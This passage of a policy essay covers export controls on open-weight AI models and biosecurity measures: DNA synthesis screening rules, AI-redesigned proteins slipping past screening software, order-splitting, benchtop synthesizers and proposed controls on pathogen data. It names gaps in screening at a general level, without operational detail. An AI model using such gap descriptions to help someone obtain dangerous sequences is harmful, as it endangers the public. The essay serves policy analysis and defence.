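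The Chinese government has more direct control over the supply of open-weight models than the US government does. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI but also for security and control. Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two. Reuters reported in July that officials had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai and discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. By October, Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, thought the strongest Chinese models were unlikely to remain free to download.

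On October 16, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry said it partly wanted to prevent misuse, and gave the example of systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. The draft covers installing models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps and other online services, which the US government tried to restrict in June. It would also completely ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

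The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, much as American law does. It also provides for simpler licensing of open-source technology exports. This suggests a company might need permission before publishing a new model, even though nobody would need a license for one that is already public. Public comments closed on November 15, and a final version could settle the question.

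*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, treated the draft proposal as a sign of a possible change in China's long-standing support for open models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argued that Beijing was making clear that it could cut off the supply, but was not doing so. The draft did not stop releases immediately, since the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became public on November 4, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

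If China kept its best models private, an American restriction would create a longer delay, because the next-best open-weight models would be further behind. The two governments could get this result without a treaty, since each has its own reasons to keep powerful models from the other. But neither could rely on it for long, because Chinese companies have used open releases to win customers abroad, and a developer in a third country could release open models in their place.

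### The case for openness

A ban on open weights would also seriously hinder scientific research. Researchers need the weights to check one another's claims and to adapt models to new problems. About one in five models in Epoch AI's survey was a modified version of an earlier one, and 58 of those came from a single family of protein models, ESM-2. O'Brien and colleagues published their own filtered models so that others could study how removing the data had changed them. Laboratories that do not qualify for a trusted-access program, including many in poorer countries, may have no way to use a capable model without open weights.

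Similar arguments apply to defense. A military or a hospital can run an open-weight model on a network disconnected from the internet, and neither its developer nor a foreign government can switch it off. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that a mix of open and closed models lets defensive tools spread widely. In an open letter that August, Microsoft (2026) argued that open weights give Americans more control over the technology they depend on. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this argument because it rents out the computers on which many customers run such models.

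Defenders benefit most from openness when they can act on what they learn as quickly as attackers can. A company that uses an open-weight model to find a flaw in its software may be able to fix it the same day, but a health agency that learns from a model how a virus might become more dangerous could need months or years to produce a vaccine. The argument that openness helps defenders is therefore weaker for biology than for hacking, at least for the few abilities that would help someone cause a pandemic.

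Most biological research does not need those abilities. Scientists can download Evo 2 and use it to study human genes, crops or bacteria. Leaving those viruses out of its training data mainly hinders scientists who study human viruses, and they would need some other arrangement, such as a separate model that only approved laboratories can use. Developers could make the same compromise with other models without waiting for export law to change, and American courts would have no government restriction to review.

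## Controls on DNA synthesis, pathogens and biological data

A copy of PGP was ready to use, but someone who designs a virus with a biological model has only a file. Making the virus takes DNA with the right sequence, living cells, equipment and skill. Governments can control several of these even if anyone can download the model.

Getting the right material is difficult even for a group with money and training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had its own laboratories and scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993 it apparently made nobody ill, partly because it had grown a harmless vaccine strain. Synthetic DNA is now another source, because a skilled laboratory can use it to make some viruses without a live sample. Researchers first did this in 2002, when DNA cost more than $10 per nucleotide, or letter. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global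 DNA synthesis* reports that the price has since fallen more than a thousandfold, while the number of people with the necessary skills has grown from dozens to many thousands.

### What a DNA supplier checks

Most laboratories order DNA by sending a company the sequence they want. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes the two checks made by companies that screen their orders. Software first compares the sequence with databases of regulated pathogens. If it finds a match, the company checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to order that sequence. Many customers do, since vaccine and diagnostic research often requires DNA from dangerous pathogens. The company should refuse an order that still looks suspicious and, where appropriate, report it to the authorities.

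A DNA supplier has better information than an AI developer whose classifier has to judge a typed question. The supplier knows the exact sequence, the delivery address and who is paying, and it can take a day to call the customer's institution. A biologist who orders a yeast gene should never notice the second check.

### Which rules are binding

For most of the past 20 years, these checks were voluntary. In 2006 a company sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly vetting the buyer. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that such incidents led suppliers to agree on common checks through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC).

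On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a US policy with much stronger enforcement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, describes it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that NIST has verified. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A violation can immediately end a recipient's funding and make the recipient ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

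The policy does not take full effect until October 2027, and it does not cover privately funded laboratories, which do an estimated quarter of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A bill by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require screening in the private sector too. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a House bill so that the rules cover every supplier.

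The European Union has proposed a broader rule but has not adopted it. The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025) would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen, with fines of up to 5 percent of worldwide annual revenue. Health ministers first debated it in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*, and Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. Britain has had official guidance since October 2024, but companies can ignore it without penalty. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that ministers were considering a law.

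### How much of the market screens

Estimates of how widely DNA suppliers screen orders depend on whether one counts companies or sales. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson et al., 2026) cites a survey that found publicly identifiable screening at only 69 of more than 700 suppliers worldwide. But according to *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*, the IGSC's members, who have all promised to screen, made up most of the global market in 2024. These findings are compatible because the largest companies are the most likely to screen, and some others may screen without advertising it. The number of companies matters more for security, since an attacker needs only one careless supplier.

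Mehta and Hopkins argue that American rules could affect about half of all orders worldwide. Americans buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign companies that want those customers would have to screen as well. Their estimate depends on a rule for the whole American market, but the November policy covers only buyers with federal money.

Even suppliers that promise to screen orders can miss dangerous ones. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a fictitious organization with no laboratory ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. Of the 38 suppliers, 36 shipped enough to reconstruct its genome, and these included 12 of the 13 IGSC members tested. Making the virus would still have taken considerable skill, but checking the customer should have stopped most of these orders. The new US policy's most valuable provision is probably that NIST will run its own tests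 of suppliers and their software.

### Sequences designed by AI

Screening software looks for similarity to known threats, so it may miss a protein that AI has redesigned. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) measured this risk in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They used open-source AI to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four screening systems, according to heise online's *Study: Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised*. The systems could not detect the variants reliably.

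The researchers then worked with the systems' makers on updates. GlobalSpec reported that the updated software caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. The remaining 3 percent may not all be real threats, because the variants were only computer predictions and nobody knows how many would have worked. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports a harder test with short pieces of redesigned sequences. Two of the four updated systems reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, the length at which the new US policy requires screening. The other two improved after further upgrades.

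Nobody could have recalled the design software, but DNA suppliers could still improve their screening for the designs it produced. An attacker also cannot easily tell which designs will pass screening, and each rejected order may alert the authorities. The advantage of screening may shrink as AI produces designs increasingly unlike anything in a database.

Google DeepMind has developed a prototype called SynthID Bio that marks AI-generated proteins without impairing their function, according to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. A supplier could use the mark to recognize AI-generated designs. But the mark helps only if the designer used a model that adds it, and people who run their own copy of an open model may be able to avoid it.

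### Benchtop machines, foreign suppliers and automated laboratories

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so no outside supplier has to see the sequence. The November policy requires these machines to run only jobs that verified screening software has authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins objected that this requirement applies only to new machines, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange older ones. That gap should narrow over time, because machines wear out and, unlike a copy of PGP, need a regular supply of chemicals.

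Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that someone could also evade screening by splitting an order among several suppliers so that none of them sees the whole. Better record-keeping would help. In June 2026 scientists and technology executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to make both screening and records mandatory. Their letter, GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, argues that records would let investigators trace a threat even if no single order looked suspicious. That might deter someone who hopes to escape punishment, but it would do little to stop a person who expects to die in the attack. Systems that compare orders across companies could flag a split order sooner, but they are still at an early stage.

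Foreign supply is a problem for controls on DNA synthesis too. In the 1990s, a Norwegian website could deliver PGP to anyone at once, whereas a DNA company has to accept an order, take payment and ship a package. But the package may hold only a tiny tube, which customs officers are unlikely to notice. Researchers interviewed in 15 African countries reported little or no screening by their suppliers. China has no national screening rule, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the IGSC.

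Zakaria and colleagues think that demanding the best available methods immediately would drive smaller suppliers away, so they would have every company start with basic sequence and identity checks, using cheap or subsidized tools, and add more over time. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds pandemic prevention, have a more ambitious goal. They want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90 percent of suppliers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad and colleagues, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). The influenza test results suggest that the second target may be harder to meet.

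Automated laboratories could reduce the skill needed to carry out an experiment. Customers of a "cloud lab" send instructions over the internet, and robots do the kind of hands-on work that novices struggled with in the trials. The 2024 US framework, which the November policy replaced, counted a cloud lab as a supplier if it made and sold DNA (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2024). That definition left out a lab that only ran experiments on material its customers sent. Such a lab can record every step and refuse work it does not understand, so it is easier to supervise than a private basement lab, but someone has to require it to check the work.

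### What screening costs

Screening costs little per order. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites an estimate of £0.95 for checking the customer on a gene-length order. But specialists have to examine flagged orders, and as DNA gets cheaper, screening makes up a larger share of the price. A company that skips it can sell for less and deliver sooner, which is one reason large suppliers support a law that would bind their competitors. Software companies in the 1990s had the opposite interest because the encryption controls did not bind their foreign rivals.

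A British analysis discussed in AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) estimated that mandatory screening would return about £3.50 for every £1 spent. Most of that return depends on a guess about how many disasters screening would prevent, but screening costs so little that preventing even one pandemic would pay for many years of it.

Screening burdens researchers who study pathogens more than other customers, because these researchers have to prove that their work is legitimate. Customers may also fear that screening will expose their unpublished designs, though engineers have built systems that check a sequence without revealing it to the screener. Esvelt expects the November policy to create a lot of work for university biosafety officers, and NIST has no guarantee of enough money to do its part.

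### Export controls and the Australia Group

The Australia Group is an informal arrangement through which about 40 governments and the European Union coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. It began in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. Members agree on common lists and apply them through their own laws, as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement do for encryption. The biological lists cover dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, as well as genetic material from them. They also cover equipment, such as large fermenters, and the know-how needed to make or use listed items. In the United States, the Commerce Department applies the lists through the EAR.

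Most of this equipment is dual-use. The same fermenter can grow a vaccine or a weapon, so officials have to consider who is buying it and why. When one member refuses a license, it tells the others, and they are supposed to consult it before approving essentially the same sale. A buyer that Germany has turned down therefore cannot simply try France. It could still try a country outside the group, such as China or Russia, though China has similar lists of its own.

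Customs officers can find a fermenter much more easily than a computer program. A sample of bacteria is harder to stop than a fermenter because it is tiny and multiplies, and many dangerous pathogens also exist in nature. Export controls therefore hinder a large weapons program, which needs industrial equipment, more than a small group that needs one tube of bacteria.

Export law also does little to regulate domestic sales. More than 50 countries have export controls that make some DNA screening necessary, according to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*. In most places, however, a supplier risks a penalty only if regulators discover that it shipped dangerous DNA abroad without a license. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* gives the example of Singapore, where export law covers synthetic DNA from listed pathogens but the domestic law on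 dangerous pathogens lists only the natural organisms.

### Whether these controls reach a model's answers

As written, export controls on biological know-how probably already cover some of an AI model's answers. An answer that gave a user abroad unpublished information needed to produce a listed pathogen would be hard to distinguish from an email containing the same information. The Dutch government took a similar view when it demanded a license for a bird-flu paper.

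The published exclusion would exempt most answers, since language models learn largely from public text. An answer is harder to classify if it combines published facts into a plan nobody has published, or solves a problem that has no published solution. An exporter normally knows what is in its documents, but an AI developer would have to decide, for each of millions of answers, whether the information was already public and whether the user was foreign. The developer would probably block most of the subject for everyone, as Anthropic did when it released Fable 5.

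A separate US criminal law forbids knowingly helping a foreign state or any organization make biological weapons, and it has no exception for published information. A developer could face serious legal trouble if it ignored clear warnings about a customer. But the law requires knowledge, so it probably does not apply when a stranger misleads the model.

Commerce could also send a developer an "is informed" letter that covers only answers that help produce listed pathogens. Such a letter would have a firmer legal basis than the June order on Fable 5.

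### Biosecurity Data Levels

Some developers leave data on dangerous viruses out of a model's training data, but others can add it back if the sequences are public. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black et al., 2026) therefore proposes controls on dangerous data that laboratories have not yet produced. Its lead author, Doni Bloomfield, is one of the law professors who argued that most AI safety laws do not violate the First Amendment.

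*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, a name that recalls the biosafety levels laboratories use to match their precautions to the microbes they handle. The more the data would help an AI model acquire a dangerous ability, the stricter the restrictions. By that standard, a single flu genome should matter less than a large set of experiments showing how mutations affect the virus's ability to spread. Most biological data would stay open, according to Briefly's *The narrow slice of data that worries biosecurity experts*, a summary of news coverage.

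Researchers with a legitimate need could still use the restricted data, under conditions that depended on the data's level. The NIH already handles many people's genetic records this way, releasing them only to approved applicants for stated purposes. Vetting researchers would be as difficult as vetting users for trusted access to AI models, and an approved researcher could leak a copy of the data.

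Withholding biological data may delay a competitor longer than withholding a mathematical idea. A good cryptographer can rediscover a cipher with pencil and paper, but a competitor who lacks a biological dataset may have to repeat thousands of experiments. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) predicts that biological AI will continue to need large datasets. Most of the data in the highest levels comes from the United States, according to the notes for a Lawfare interview with two of the proposal's authors, *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*. The NIH could therefore restrict much of it through the terms of its grants. The controls would have less effect if other countries began to produce and publish such data.

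The main objection from open science is that the most sensitive data may also be the most urgently needed. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the system would have worked early in the pandemic. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and vaccine developers began using it within days. Later that year, laboratories openly published measurements of how mutations affected how well the virus attached to human cells, which helped others judge new variants. Even a few weeks of review could have done real harm.

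An automatic exemption for genomes from an outbreak would solve part of this problem. Results from the mutation experiments are harder to exempt, because the same results can help one laboratory update a vaccine and another make a virus more dangerous. Officials could approve qualified laboratories before an emergency, so that those laboratories would have access on the first day. That would not help scientists who joined the work later, or outsiders who wanted to check the results.

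### Legal challenges

DNA screening is in a much stronger legal position than the encryption controls were, because DNA is a physical product that people don't buy mainly to read. The November policy also works by attaching conditions to federal funding, which recipients can decline. But the policy is politically vulnerable because a future president can change it without Congress's approval.

Restrictions on data are more vulnerable to legal challenge, because scientists normally communicate by publishing experimental results. The government can attach conditions to research it pays for, but the Supreme Court has limited its power to use grants to control what recipients say outside the funded project. A mandatory system that also covered privately funded research would require some scientists to get permission before publishing, as the rules did in Bernstein's case. The government would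 have a better argument than it had then if it restricted only a few kinds of data and could show how each would make a model more dangerous. It would also need to decide requests quickly and give scientists access to a court.
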